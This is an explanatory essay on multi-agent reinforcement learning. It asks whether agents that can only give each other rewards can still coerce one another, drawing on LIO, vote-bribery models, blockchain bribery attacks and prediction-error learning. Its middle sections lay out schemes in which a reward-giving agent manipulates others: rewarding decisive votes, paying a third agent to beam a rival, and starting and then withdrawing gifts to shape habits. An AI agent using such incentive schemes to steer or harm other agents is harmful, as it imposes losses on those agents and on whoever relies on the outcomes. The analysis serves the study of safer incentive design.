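# Can Agents That Can Only Give Rewards Still Coerce? Offers, Threats and Withheld Gifts in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

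## What is a gift-only channel, and why might it seem safe from coercion?

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones weighted less. The return is written r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Many agents also have a critic, which predicts the return from the current situation. Training makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the critic predicted, and less likely if it turns out worse.

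Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such learners in one environment, each with its own rewards. They often do badly in social dilemmas, where the choice that is best for each agent is bad for the group. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) uses a common version of the best-known one, the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both agents cooperate, each gets −1, and if both defect, each gets −2. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. An agent gets 1 more by defecting whatever the other does, so agents that learn independently tend to both defect and get −2 each, although they could have gotten −1 each by cooperating.

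One remedy is to change the agents' rewards. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) used an outside planner that observed the learners and gave them both rewards and punishments. In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) let the agents reward each other. They called these rewards peer rewards and believed they were the first to study them in multi-agent reinforcement learning.

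A gift-only channel lets agents add to one another's rewards but never subtract from them. At each step, an agent's total reward is its environment reward, which comes from the task, plus any gifts from other agents.

### The founding designs

Lupu and Precup made gifting an action that agents could choose, like moving or turning. They tested this in Harvest, a game in which ten agents collect apples. Apples regrow only where other apples remain nearby, so greedy picking destroys the supply. When an agent chose to gift, it split a reward of 1 equally among the agents within range.

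Lupu and Precup tried three rules for where the gifted reward comes from. Under zero-sum gifting, a gift of value g immediately reduces the giver's own reward by g, and an agent may give as often as it likes. Under a fixed budget, each agent starts an episode (one complete play of the game) with 40 units that it can use only for gifts, so giving doesn't reduce its reward and keeping the units doesn't increase it. A replenishable budget starts at zero and grows by 1 for every two apples the agent collects; gifts received do not refill it. Zero-sum gifting leaves the group's total reward unchanged, while gifts from either kind of budget increase it. They noted that a large enough budget could draw the agents away from the task.

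All three are gift-only. A recipient cannot lose anything through the channel, and in the zero-sum case the giver bears the loss. But "gift-only" describes only the channel, and agents may still be able to harm each other in other ways. Harvest's agents also had a beam that removed a rival from play for 25 time steps, during which the rival could neither gather apples nor receive gifts.

A giver in Harvest could hardly have bargained with anyone, because Lupu and Precup kept actions private and made the agents indistinguishable, so it could not tie a gift to what a particular recipient had done. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) shows the same limit in theory. It proves that zero-sum gifting does not change equilibrium behaviour in games played once, since an agent that must give at the same moment as everyone acts can only lose reward by giving.

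*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents an agent called Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO). A LIO agent has an ordinary policy and a separate learned gift function. The gift function is a neural network that takes the agent's own observation and the actions all the other agents have just chosen, and outputs a gift amount for each of those agents. A sigmoid squeezes each amount into the range from 0 to 1, and a fixed multiplier then scales it, so every gift stays between zero and a cap.

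This function is a gift schedule, a rule for how much reward the giver gives for each action the recipient might take. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the schedule consists of two numbers, the gift for cooperating and the gift for defecting. Before gifts, cooperating earns the recipient 1 less than defecting, so the recipient does better to cooperate when the gift for cooperating exceeds the gift for defecting by more than 1.

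Yang and colleagues' Escape Room game shows why an agent would use such a schedule. In the two-player version, one agent can collect 10 by leaving through a door, but the door opens only if the other agent pulls a lever, which costs that agent 1. Neither agent has an incentive to pull the lever from its environment reward alone. If the agent at the door pays the other 2 for pulling it, the puller comes out 1 ahead and the giver 8 ahead. The payment is a conditional gift if the giver pays only when the recipient pulls the lever, and not paying because the recipient didn't pull it is withholding. The recipient isn't told the schedule and has to learn it by acting and observing what it receives.

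The giver trains its gift function to increase its own environment reward, by tracing how its gifts changed what the recipient learned. A separate term penalizes the gift function for the amount it gives. The weight on this penalty was zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments and 0.0001 in Cleanup, a game in which someone must clear waste from a river before apples will grow for anyone. Even with this penalty, LIO does not deduct gifts from the giver's reward, as Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*. The group's total reward can therefore rise when agents give.

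Yang and colleagues capped gifts at 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and at 2 in both Escape Room and Cleanup. They say they chose these caps so that gifts could outweigh any penalty or lost opportunity from cooperating, and they don't mention protecting the recipient. Fitting the cap to one set of payoffs also doesn't ensure robust cooperation. Altmann and colleagues found that LIO's cooperation degraded when they only rescaled the payoffs, which they attribute to learned gift sizes being tied to the scale of the rewards.

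Yang and colleagues wrote that it is an open question how to prevent an agent from misusing its gift function to exploit others, and they pointed to research on reward tampering (interference with the process that produces an agent's rewards) for possible answers. They also noted that a LIO recipient cannot refuse a gift, and suggested that a more intelligent agent might accept some gifts and reject others after judging the giver's behaviour.

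Researchers still use these designs. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (Kölle, Hager and colleagues, 2026) tested zero-sum and fixed-budget gifting on agents built from simulated quantum circuits, with gifts of 1 and a budget of 10 per episode. Kong and colleagues' agent, LASE, gives away a fraction of each reward it receives, and gives more to co-players whose actions have helped it. The fraction is never negative, but the reward can be. In one of their test games, an agent can lose 2 points in a single step, and a fraction of that loss would be a negative payment. By their formula, LASE is therefore a gift-only channel only where the environment reward cannot fall below zero.

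### Channels that can also take away

*Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, 2021) describes a channel that is close to the opposite of a gift-only one. Each agent chooses its own action and may also name an action to penalize. If its partner took that action, the channel subtracts a fixed amount from the partner's reward and adds the same amount to the penalizer's. The design rewards the penalizer because, in earlier work, punishing reduced the punisher's own reward, which gives every agent an incentive to leave the punishing to others.

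A penalty can push an agent below its environment reward, which no schedule of gifts can do, however hostile the giver. In Schmid and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, payoffs run from −0.5 to 1.5, and a penalty of 2 gave the best results. When both agents defect, each earns 0 from the game. If one agent has specified a penalty for defection and the other has specified none, the penalized agent ends the round at −2, well below the game's lowest payoff.

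Several current channels also let agents reduce each other's rewards. In DRIVE, a method from Altmann and colleagues, neighbouring agents exchange the differences between their rewards, so an agent doing well at its neighbours' expense loses reward. In MATE, a request-and-reply protocol that Kölle and colleagues tested alongside gifting, an agent sends its neighbours a token when its situation is improving, and a neighbour that is still doing badly even with the token replies with a negative one. Outside classic reinforcement learning, *CoopEval* (2026) has agents built on large language models propose contracts to each other in social dilemmas. A contract is a zero-sum change to the payoffs, so it may lower a player's payoff, but it takes effect only if the players accept it. This consent requirement protects players, as a ban on negative payments might elsewhere.

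Designers of gift-only channels rarely cite protection as a reason for leaving out penalties. Lupu and Precup chose gifting because it was arguably the simplest peer reward to study. Yang and colleagues explain the upper limit of LIO's range but not the lower limit. In LASE, the formula for the fraction of reward to give can produce negative values, which would mean taking reward from the other agent. Kong and colleagues replace these values with zero because handling them becomes "intricate", particularly when the other agent is uncooperative, and because that sort of competition was not their subject. MEDIATE, an extension of MATE, comes closest to a protective motive. Kölle and colleagues say it keeps token values at zero or above "to ensure niceness", though an agent can still reply with the negative of a token.

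None of these designers says they excluded negative payments to prevent coercion. The following argument is a reconstruction of why the restriction might reassure someone, so it would be unfair to hold the designers to it.

### The safety argument

Philosophers usually sort conditional proposals into threats and offers by comparing the refusal outcome, which is what the recipient ends up with if it does not comply, with a baseline. A proposal is a threat if the refusal outcome is worse for the recipient than the baseline, and an offer if it is not.

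Two cases from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* illustrate the comparison. An armed robber tells a passer-by that he will harm her unless she hands over her valuables. People who keep their valuables normally come to no harm, so refusing leaves her worse off than the normal baseline, and the robber has made a threat. A salesman will provide a holiday only if the customer pays. People normally don't get free holidays, so refusing leaves her no worse off than the baseline, and the salesman has made an offer.

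A conditional gift looks like the salesman's proposal. The agent at the lever gets 2 for pulling it and no gift for staying put, and no gift is what it would have had without the channel. Generalized, the thought becomes an argument:

1. To coerce an agent is to threaten to make it worse off unless it complies.
2. A payment of zero or more makes nobody worse off.
3. So agents that can only make payments of zero or more cannot coerce one another through those payments.

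Premise 1 follows a widely held view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people often hold that threats coerce and offers do not because a threat proposes to make its recipient worse off than it would otherwise have been. David Zimmerman and others have argued that some offers also coerce. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay shaped the modern debate, thought coercion required more than a threat. The coercer must communicate a claim, the other party must find it credible, and the coercion must succeed. LIO has no messages, so it is debatable whether a schedule that a recipient learns by experience counts as a communicated claim.

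The argument's weak point is that neither premise specifies a baseline for "worse off". Suppose a giver has paid a recipient 2 every round, asking nothing in return, and then makes the payment conditional on some new service. A recipient that refuses and receives nothing is no worse off than if the channel had never existed, but it is 2 worse off than it was the round before. The conclusion follows only if both premises use the same baseline, and premise 2 is obviously true only when its baseline is a world without gifts.

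Premise 2 therefore depends on exactly what a ban on negative payments guarantees a recipient, and on how a withheld reward affects a learner. If a missing gift and a penalty push the policy in the same direction, they may differ only in how they are recorded.

Applying Premise 1 requires a baseline. If the baseline is what the recipient has come to expect, or what the giver owes it, some withheld gifts would count as threats. A third option, the no-incentive baseline, is what would have happened if the giver had not tried to influence the recipient through gifts. Its usefulness depends on whether anyone can compute it when past gifts have already shaped the agents' behaviour.

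A giver may be able to coerce by withholding gifts and still have no reason to. Judging the conclusion in practice therefore also requires knowing when such a threat benefits the giver and whether trained agents have ever been observed making one, and neither premise settles these questions.

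## What does a ban on negative payments guarantee the recipient?

Premise 2 of the safety argument, that a payment of zero or more makes nobody worse off, is true only if the other agents behave as they would have without the gifts. In that case, gifts cannot lower the best return the recipient can achieve.

To prove this, fix the policies of all the other agents. They may react to what the recipient does, but they must react the same way with gifts as without. Let V(π) be the recipient's expected return from the environment under policy π, and let G(π) be the expected discounted sum of its gifts. No gift is negative, so G(π) is at least zero for every policy. Let π* be the policy that earns the most without gifts. The recipient can still follow π* with gifts, earning V(π*) + G(π*), which is at least V(π*). The best policy with gifts does at least as well as π*, so it earns at least V(π*).

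The proof holds whatever the giver's motives are, and the gift schedule can be random or change over time. The proof would fail if penalties were allowed, because G(π*) could then be negative.

The guarantee covers only total reward, including gifts, so an agent's environment reward may still fall. In the Escape Room, the agent paid to pull the lever gains overall, but its environment reward drops from 0 to −1. This matters if the agent's owner cares about the task and sees gifts only as a training signal. The guarantee also applies to the best return available, which a learner may fail to find. Finally, it assumes that gifts don't change how other agents behave, although a giver usually pays in order to change behaviour.

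### Three voters who all gain by voting yes

Suppose three agents vote by majority on a measure that gives each of them -3 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Without gifts, voting no is never worse than voting yes and is better when the other two split, so the measure should fail.

A giver that wants the measure to pass now promises a reward to every agent that votes yes. The reward is 4 if the agent's vote is decisive, meaning that the measure would have failed without it, and 0.1 otherwise. Agents that vote no get nothing from the giver. The table shows one agent's total reward for each way the other two could vote.

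| The other two vote | This agent votes no | This agent votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | 0 | 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 |
| One yes, one no | 0 | −3 + 4 = 1 |
| Both yes | −3 | −3 + 0.1 = −2.9 |

Voting yes is best for the agent however the other two vote. If they both vote no, the measure fails anyway, and a yes vote earns 0.1 with no loss. If they split, a yes vote passes the measure, but the gift of 4 exceeds the agent's loss of 3. If they both vote yes, the agent loses 3 either way, but a yes vote still earns it 0.1.

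All three agents therefore vote yes, and the measure passes 3–0. No vote is decisive, since the measure would still have passed 2–1 if any one agent had voted no. The giver pays each agent 0.1, for a total of 0.3, and never pays the 4. Each recipient ends at −2.9 instead of 0.

The guarantee still holds for each voter separately. If the other two vote yes, an agent's best return is −3 without gifts and −2.9 with them. But the guarantee doesn't account for the fact that the gifts are also the reason the other two vote yes.

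The scheme comes from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, whose *Bribing Voters* (2007) showed that an outsider can manipulate a committee's decisions at no cost if it can reward decisive votes differently from others. In a 2004 draft, he illustrated this with a developer who wants to buy a green space from three neighbours at a very low price. She offers each neighbour a penny for a yes vote, plus full compensation for the loss if that vote is decisive. Dal Bó assumed that bribes can never be negative, so the developer has the same powers as a giver in a gift-only channel. The outcome is inefficient whenever her gain is smaller than the neighbours' combined loss, which is 9 in the example above.

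The result holds for committees of any size and any majority rule short of unanimity. With a single decider, or under unanimity, every yes vote is decisive and the giver has to pay the full compensation it promised. Talking beforehand doesn't help the voters, because each still does better by voting yes after agreeing to vote no.

Dal Bó's voters know what the giver has promised. Reinforcement learners usually have to discover it, but they would still tend to learn to vote yes. If each of the other two votes yes with probability p, an agent gains on average 0.1 + 1.8p(1 − p) by voting yes instead of no. This is positive for every p, so trial and error pushes all three towards yes. During training, however, the giver owes 8 whenever the measure passes 2–1, because both yes votes are then decisive.

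### Could an existing design do this?

LIO's gift function could represent such a schedule, because it takes every other agent's action as input before setting each gift, so one voter's gift can depend on how the others voted. But the cap rules out this particular schedule, which needs a gift of 4, because Yang and colleagues allowed at most 3.

But a cap of 2 doesn't protect voters from smaller measures. If a measure lowers each agent's reward by 1, a giver can promise 1.5 for a decisive yes vote and 0.1 for any other yes vote, and each voter ends at −0.9. Ten such measures would leave each voter at −9. The cap limits how much voters lose to this scheme on each vote, but not the number of votes. Yang and colleagues did not test a voting game, so their results don't show whether LIO would learn such a payment schedule.

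Restricting what the gift can depend on protects recipients better. Dal Bó shows that if the developer can pay each neighbour only according to that neighbour's own vote, she has to compensate two of the three in full. In the example, her total payment rises from 0.3 to slightly more than 6. The same is true if the ballot is secret and she can pay only according to the result. These limits make harmful schemes more expensive but don't rule them out. A developer who gains 7 from the measure would still pay two voters a little over 3 each, and the third would end at −3 with no gift.

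Dal Bó also considered whether voters would believe such large promises, and assumed in a 2003 draft that they ignore promises that add up to more than the developer stands to gain. The developer can still pass the measure at almost no cost if her gain exceeds the combined loss of some pair of voters, which here means more than 6, because voters then believe she could buy a majority.

### The same trick on blockchains

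A similar scheme worries designers of blockchains, which rely on many independent participants agreeing about a shared record. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) credits the scheme to Andrew Miller. The target was SchellingCoin, a system in which people vote on whether something is true and earn a reward P if they vote with the majority. An attacker who wants the false answer to win promises P plus a little more to anyone who votes for that answer, but only if it loses.

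If the false answer loses, its voters get slightly more than P from the attacker, while honest voters get P. If it wins, its voters get P from the system and honest voters get nothing. Voting for the false answer pays better in both cases, so it wins and the attacker owes nothing.

Unlike Dal Bó's neighbours, these voters don't lose from the attack, because they end with P, as they would have if they had all voted honestly. The attack instead harms whoever relies on the answer. It is good evidence that a promise can control a group without being paid, but weaker evidence that gifts can harm their recipients.

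Buterin describes a partial defence in which voters put down deposits and those in the minority lose more of their deposit when the vote is closer. The attacker then has to promise more than the deposit. This protects the system by taking money from voters, which a gift-only channel cannot do. He also notes that bitcoin-style mining has the same theoretical flaw but has survived, possibly because enough participants are altruistic.

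Later work suggests that spreading power among more participants can make bribery cheaper. Newman, in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, argues that a small miner has little reason to refuse a bribe, because its choice barely affects whether an attack succeeds and most of the damage from a successful attack falls on others. Bribery may still be expensive in practice. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents working contracts for bribing Ethereum's validators, who vote on which version of its record counts. The paper calculates a best bribe of 9.23 ETH, or about $34,000, per validator for a contract that pays validators to leave.

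### When the giver changes its own conduct

The guarantee can fail even with only one recipient if the giver changes its own behavior. *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (2005), by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie, covers games in which players first make binding promises to pay one another, depending on what everyone does. The payments cannot be negative. In a 2002 draft, Jackson and Wilkie analyze two firms that each choose how much to produce. Production is free, and the price falls as total output rises.

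Suppose the price is 30 minus total output. Without promises, each firm makes 10 units, sells them at 10 each and earns 100. Now suppose only the first firm can make promises. It promises to pay the second firm 900 if its own output is anything other than 18 units. No sales revenue could make up for that payment, so the first firm is committed to 18. The second firm's best response in the market would be to make 6 units and earn 36. The first firm offers it 36, or slightly more, to make nothing.

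The first firm then sells 18 units at a price of 12, takes in 216, pays the second firm 36 and keeps 180. The second firm received a gift and paid no penalty, but its earnings fell from 100 to 36. Once the first firm has committed to 18 units, the second can do no better than take the gift. The loss comes from that commitment, which the first firm made by promising money it will never have to pay.

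This outcome depends on the second firm being unable to make promises. Otherwise, it could cancel the commitment by promising to hand the 900 back. Cancelling is harder with three or more players. A player can bind itself by promising a large sum to each of the others, because to cancel this, any one of them would have to return everyone's share while receiving only its own.

Letting everyone make promises can help recipients as well as hurt them. Jackson and Wilkie prove that, with three or more players, every equilibrium of the original game can survive when everyone may make promises. In the voting example, rejecting the measure can therefore remain stable if the voters can also make binding promises. Passing it can remain stable too, because three yes votes were already an equilibrium, since no agent could change the result alone. The giver therefore wins easily in the example partly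 because no one else can make promises.

A LIO agent could not copy the first firm's promise exactly, because its gift function does not take the agent's own current action as input. But its policy keeps learning alongside the gift function, so its behavior in the task can still change.

### Paying a third party to do the harm

A giver can also pay one agent to hurt another. In Harvest, for instance, an agent can hit a rival with a beam that puts the rival out of play for 25 steps. Suppose a giver wants agent A to stay away from a patch of apples. It pays agent B a reward of 1 for hitting A, but only when A is in the patch. If A normally picks an apple every five steps, A loses five apples each time it is hit.

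No payment in this arrangement is negative, and A need not receive any payment. A's best return falls because the gift changes B's behaviour. If A learns to stay away, the giver stops paying B, so the giver pays little once the threat works. Harvest's agents could not have arranged this in the original experiments, where actions were private. LIO's gift function could represent it if the giver can observe where A is, because the gift to B can depend on what both A and B do.

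*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) gives a general account of why a giver would want to do this. It studies a principal who makes offers to several agents when each agent's dealings with the principal affect the others. The principal's profit is the total surplus minus what the agents could get by refusing, so the principal gains by making refusal worse for them.

One of his examples is an established seller that pays buyers to sign contracts promising not to buy from a rival. The rival is less likely to enter the market as more buyers sign. A buyer that refuses gets the benefit of competition only if the rival enters, so every payment to another buyer lowers what refusal is worth. (Blocking a recipient's alternatives in this way also raises the matter of what the recipient is owed.)

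Segal found that if the principal can make its dealings with each agent depend on how the others respond, its best plan is to offer everyone an efficient arrangement and threaten any agent that refuses with the harshest possible punishment. In his model, an agent that refuses neither trades with the principal nor pays it anything, so the principal can punish that agent only through its dealings with the others, as it punishes A through B.

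This plan makes every agent's answer affect the whole arrangement, which Segal thought implausible for large groups. He showed that a little noise undermines the plan. If each agent has a small chance of being unable to respond, perhaps because its acceptance is lost in the mail, a single refusal barely affects the outcome in a large enough group. This protects agents less in small groups, which most experiments with learning agents use.

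### Gifts that start a habit and then stop

Suppose an agent chooses between a lever that pays 1 and a lever that pays nothing. A giver adds 2 to the second lever until the agent learns to pull it 99% of the time, and then the gifts stop. The agent's best available return is the same as before the gifts, because it could go back to the first lever at once, but it now tries that lever in only 1% of rounds. For a standard policy-gradient learner, the average speed of relearning is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of choosing the first lever. At 1%, relearning is about 25 times slower than at 50%. If the habit lasts long enough, the agent loses more than the gifts were worth.

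With two learners, the damage can be permanent, because temporary gifts can change the behavior the agents settle on. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* shows a beneficial change of this kind in the Stag Hunt. Two agents get 2 each if they hunt together, and an agent that forages gets 1 whatever the other does. In the medium-risk version, an agent that hunts alone loses 6. Agents that could give each other gifts during training settled on hunting together more often, and the gifts had stopped by the time they settled.

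The same mechanism can work in reverse. In a hypothetical example with the published game's payoffs, both agents are hunting and an outsider pays one of them 1.5 per round to forage. That agent now gets 2.5 instead of 2, so it switches. Its partner, left hunting alone at −6, learns to forage too. The outsider then stops paying. Neither agent will go back to hunting by itself, because a lone hunter gets −6, so both are left with 1 per round instead of 2, even though the partner never received a gift.

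### Is any of this coercion?

Someone who trusts gift-only channels could accept these examples and still deny that the giver coerced anyone. In the vote, each agent gained by accepting its offer, whatever the others did. Dal Bó calls the result a "multilateral prisoners' dilemma". On this view, the voters suffered from manipulation or a failure of collective action, and they would have been fine if they could have bound themselves to vote no.

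This seems right for the voting example. A robber's victim is harmed only if she refuses, whereas a voter loses 3 whether it refuses or complies, because the other two pass the measure anyway. A voter that refuses is not punished and only misses out on a gift of 0.1.

The definition of a threat can still classify this proposal as one if the baseline removes every promise. A voter who refuses gets −3 but would have had 0 if the giver had promised nothing to anyone, so refusal looks worse than the no-incentive baseline. If the baseline removes only the promise to this voter and keeps the other two, the voter still gets −3, and the proposal is an offer. Anyone using this baseline with several recipients has to specify which promises to remove. Removing all of them gives an odd result here, because it counts as a threat a loss that the voter cannot avoid by complying.

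So the reply distinguishes the vote from coercion, but premise 2 still fails, because the voters are worse off as a result of payments that were all positive.

The reply also doesn't cover the agent in the apple patch. A loses five apples if it refuses and keeps them if it complies, and B would have had no reason to fire without the giver's payments. The giver is making a threat in the ordinary sense, as is a robber who hires someone else to hold the gun. The channel carries only gifts, but they lead B to fire the beam that harms A, so a designer who wants to rule out coercion has to look at what agents can do to each other in the task as well as at the sign of the payments.

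If there are only two agents and neither can hurt the other in the task, the giver's only possible threat against refusal is to withhold a gift the recipient would otherwise have received.

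## Does withholding a reward teach a learner the same thing as a penalty?

Withholding a reward teaches a learner the same thing as a penalty, on average, as long as the learner cannot leave and the task's length is fixed. How the learner's behaviour changes depends on the difference between what it gets for complying and what it gets for refusing. A giver can create the same difference by giving a reward of 2 only for compliance or by taking away 2 for refusal. This follows from a calculation that Yang and colleagues made to prove that two LIO agents learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

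### The difference formula

Without gifts, the recipient earns 1 less by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the giver does. If the recipient gets a gift of C for cooperating and D for defecting, then cooperating instead of defecting changes its reward by C − D − 1.

Yang and colleagues analyzed an idealized recipient that ignores earlier rounds and adjusts its probability of cooperating in whichever direction raises its expected return. Each update is

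new probability = old probability + α/(1 − γ) × (C − D − 1)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and the factor 1/(1 − γ) converts a reward per round into a discounted return over infinitely many rounds.

The formula also works with negative numbers, which stand for penalties. The table shows the recipient's total reward under three schedules, all with C − D − 1 equal to 1.

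| Gift for cooperating, gift for defecting | Both cooperate | Only the recipient defects | Only the recipient cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 1, −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 0, −2 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |

The recipient learns to cooperate at the same speed under all three schedules. But each row is 1 lower than the row above it in every column, so the recipient is much worse off under the last schedule. With Yang and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, the same behaviour earns a return 200 lower under (0, −2) than under (2, 0).

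The giver's learning is symmetric too. In the proof, each update raises the gift for cooperation (C) and lowers the gift for defection (D) by the same amount, because both changes are equally effective at making the recipient cooperate. The proof sets no lower limit on D, so D could fall below zero and become a penalty. In the trained agents, the sigmoid keeps D above zero.

### What the critic adds

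The formula assumes that the recipient has access to its exact expected return. In practice, a learner tries one action at a time and receives one reward. A simple policy-gradient learner with two actions stores a preference value for each. After acting, it changes the value for the chosen action by the reward times the probability of the other action.

Suppose a recipient cooperates half the time and its partner always cooperates. Under (2, 0), cooperating earns 1 and shifts the recipient towards cooperation by 0.5, while defecting earns 0 and causes no shift. Under (0, −2), cooperating earns −1 and shifts it away from cooperation by 0.5, while defecting earns −2 and shifts it towards cooperation by 1. The average shift towards cooperation is 0.25 in both cases, but the individual shifts vary more under (0, −2).

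A critic removes this discrepancy. The learner replaces the raw reward with the prediction error:

prediction error = reward + γ × (estimate for the next situation) − (estimate for the current situation)

If the example lasts only one round, there is no next situation, and the critic's estimate settles at the average reward, which is 0.5 under (2, 0) and −1.5 under (0, −2). Under both schedules, cooperating then gives an error of +0.5 and defecting gives −0.5, so each individual update is the same under either one. Yang and colleagues used a critic of this kind in Cleanup, but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Escape Room.

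The prediction error also shows why a missing gift can act like a penalty. Suppose complying and refusing earn the same reward from the task, so only gifts and penalties matter. The error is −2 whether the critic predicts a gift of 2 and nothing arrives, or predicts nothing and a penalty of 2 arrives.

A recipient usually complies some of the time, with probability p. If the giver pays 2 for compliance, the critic's estimate settles at 2p. Refusal then gives an error of −2p and compliance gives 2(1 − p). If the giver instead penalizes refusal by 2, the estimate settles at −2(1 − p), and both errors are the same as with the payment.

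| Chance of complying | Estimate with the gift | Estimate with the penalty | Error after refusing (both) | Error after complying (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | −1.8 | −0.2 | +1.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 90% | 1.8 | −0.2 | −1.8 | +0.2 |

While the recipient rarely complies, it learns mostly from the positive prediction error when it does. Once it nearly always complies, compliance produces almost no error, but a rare refusal produces a negative error almost as large as the gift. The same pattern holds for penalties.

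### A shock that fades and a pull that lasts

A giver that stops paying altogether has a different effect from one that pays only for compliance.

If a recipient has received 2 every round whatever it did and the gifts then stop, the critic's first error is −2. But the same shortfall follows every action, so the policy updates cancel out on average, and the recipient learns nothing about which action to prefer. The error also shrinks as the critic adjusts. In a one-round task, a critic that corrects a tenth of its error each time halves the error in about seven rounds. In an endless task with a discount factor of 0.99, the critic's estimate starts at 200. The first error is still −2, but at the same correction rate it takes about 690 rounds to halve.

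A conditional gift pushes the recipient towards compliance as long as the recipient sometimes complies and sometimes refuses. The critic cannot cancel this effect because it has only one estimate for the situation, which lies between the result of complying and the result of refusing.

Both effects appear when a giver makes a customary gift of 2 conditional on compliance. At first the recipient's critic still predicts 2, so complying produces a prediction error of 0 and refusing produces −2. The errors are the same for a recipient that has never had a gift and suddenly faces a penalty of 2 for refusing. For a recipient that has never had a gift and is offered 2 for complying, they are +2 and 0. Once the critics have converged, the errors for all three recipients are 2(1 − p) for complying and −2p for refusing, where p is the probability of complying.

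An observer can therefore tell from the learner's errors whether the giver withdrew an old gift or offered a new one, but only if they start watching before the critics settle.

### The parallel in animals

Psychologists who study animal learning distinguish positive punishment, which adds something unpleasant after an action, from negative punishment, which takes away something pleasant. Both make the action less frequent.

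The firing of some brain cells also resembles the prediction error. According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than predicted and less when it is worse, and they don't respond to a fully predicted reward. In rats, *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* found that the drop in firing after a missing reward was largest at the start of a block of trials and shrank as the rats learned the new pattern, much as a critic's prediction error shrinks with learning. *The Neural Correlates of Cued Reward Omission* describes animal studies in which neurons in the lateral habenula, a brain region that can inhibit dopamine neurons, responded to both missing rewards and unpleasant events.

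The parallel is only partial. A neuron's firing rate cannot drop below zero, so dopamine has less room to fall than to rise. *Dopamine error signal to actively cope with lack of expected reward* also reports that some dopamine neurons in rats fire more when a reward unexpectedly fails to arrive, and links this activity to the rats changing their behaviour to get the next reward.

### Where gifts and penalties come apart

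The equivalence depends on adding the same constant to the reward for every action, and on that constant affecting nothing else. The constant matters most when the recipient can leave. For example, the recipient in the three schedules from the Prisoner's Dilemma might be able to quit at any time and receive a reward of 0 from then on. Before gifts, it would receive −1 per step for staying and complying, and 0 for staying and refusing.

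Under (2, 0), complying earns 1 per step, so the recipient stays and complies. Under (1, −1), complying earns 0, so the recipient gains nothing by staying. Under (0, −2), complying earns −1 and refusing earns −2, so it leaves. A giver that can only reward has to make staying worthwhile, while a giver that uses penalties needs a recipient that cannot leave or that earns enough from the task to outweigh them. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) makes the same point about rewards in general, showing that in tasks of varying length, a constant added to the reward can determine whether ending the task is desirable.

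A recipient that cannot quit may still affect how long an episode lasts. According to *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), adding a constant to every reward is harmless provided that every possible course of events from a given situation has the same length. The Escape Room breaks this condition because an episode ends when an agent leaves through the door, or after five steps if none does.

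Suppose one agent is waiting at the door and pays the other 1.5 for pulling the lever and nothing for staying put. Pulling costs 1, so the recipient nets 0.5 whether it pulls at once or on the last step, and any discounting makes pulling at once better. If both gifts rise by 0.5, pulling at once nets 1, but staying put for four steps and then pulling nets 3. The recipient now does best by stalling, even though the difference between the gifts is still 1.5. A designer could restore the equivalence by giving every episode the same length.

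Penalties are also better than gifts at getting a recipient to try something new. A recipient that never complies never discovers the gift for complying, but a penalty for refusing affects it immediately and, until the critic adjusts, pushes it away from what it is doing. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) found a related effect in a toy task with Q-learning, a method that estimates the return from each action. Subtracting a constant from every reward made the learner find a good policy much faster, because actions it had already tried looked worse than untried ones, whose estimates were still at their starting values. Adding a constant instead favours actions the learner already knows. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also treats a constant shift as equivalent to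 starting with estimates that are too high or too low.

Yang and colleagues dealt with this by making recipients choose some moves at random, so that they would discover the gifts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they gradually reduced the share of random moves from 100% to 1%. At 1%, a recipient that otherwise always defects still cooperates about once every 200 rounds. It would eventually receive the gift that way, but it would have received a penalty for defecting in almost every round.

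Even when exploration is not a problem, a large constant can slow learning. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent moves through three situations in a cycle and earns 3 once per cycle. With a discount factor of 0.8, the correct value estimates for the three situations run from 3.93 to 6.15. With 0.99, they run from 98.99 to 101.01. The gap between best and worst is about 2 in both cases, but with 0.99 the critic has to learn a number near 100 before it can distinguish a gap of 2. In the paper's experiments, standard methods did much worse when a problem's rewards were shifted by a constant, while methods that first subtract the average reward were unaffected. So an agent in a real system may learn at different speeds from (2, 0) and (0, −2), though which is faster depends on the rewards the task already gives.

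A cap on gifts limits how far withholding one is equivalent to a penalty. LIO caps gifts at 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the gift for complying can exceed the gift for refusing by at most 3. If penalties of up to 3 were also allowed, the difference could reach 6. That could make a recipient comply even if it meant losing 4 or 5 of its own reward, which is more than any permitted gift could offset.

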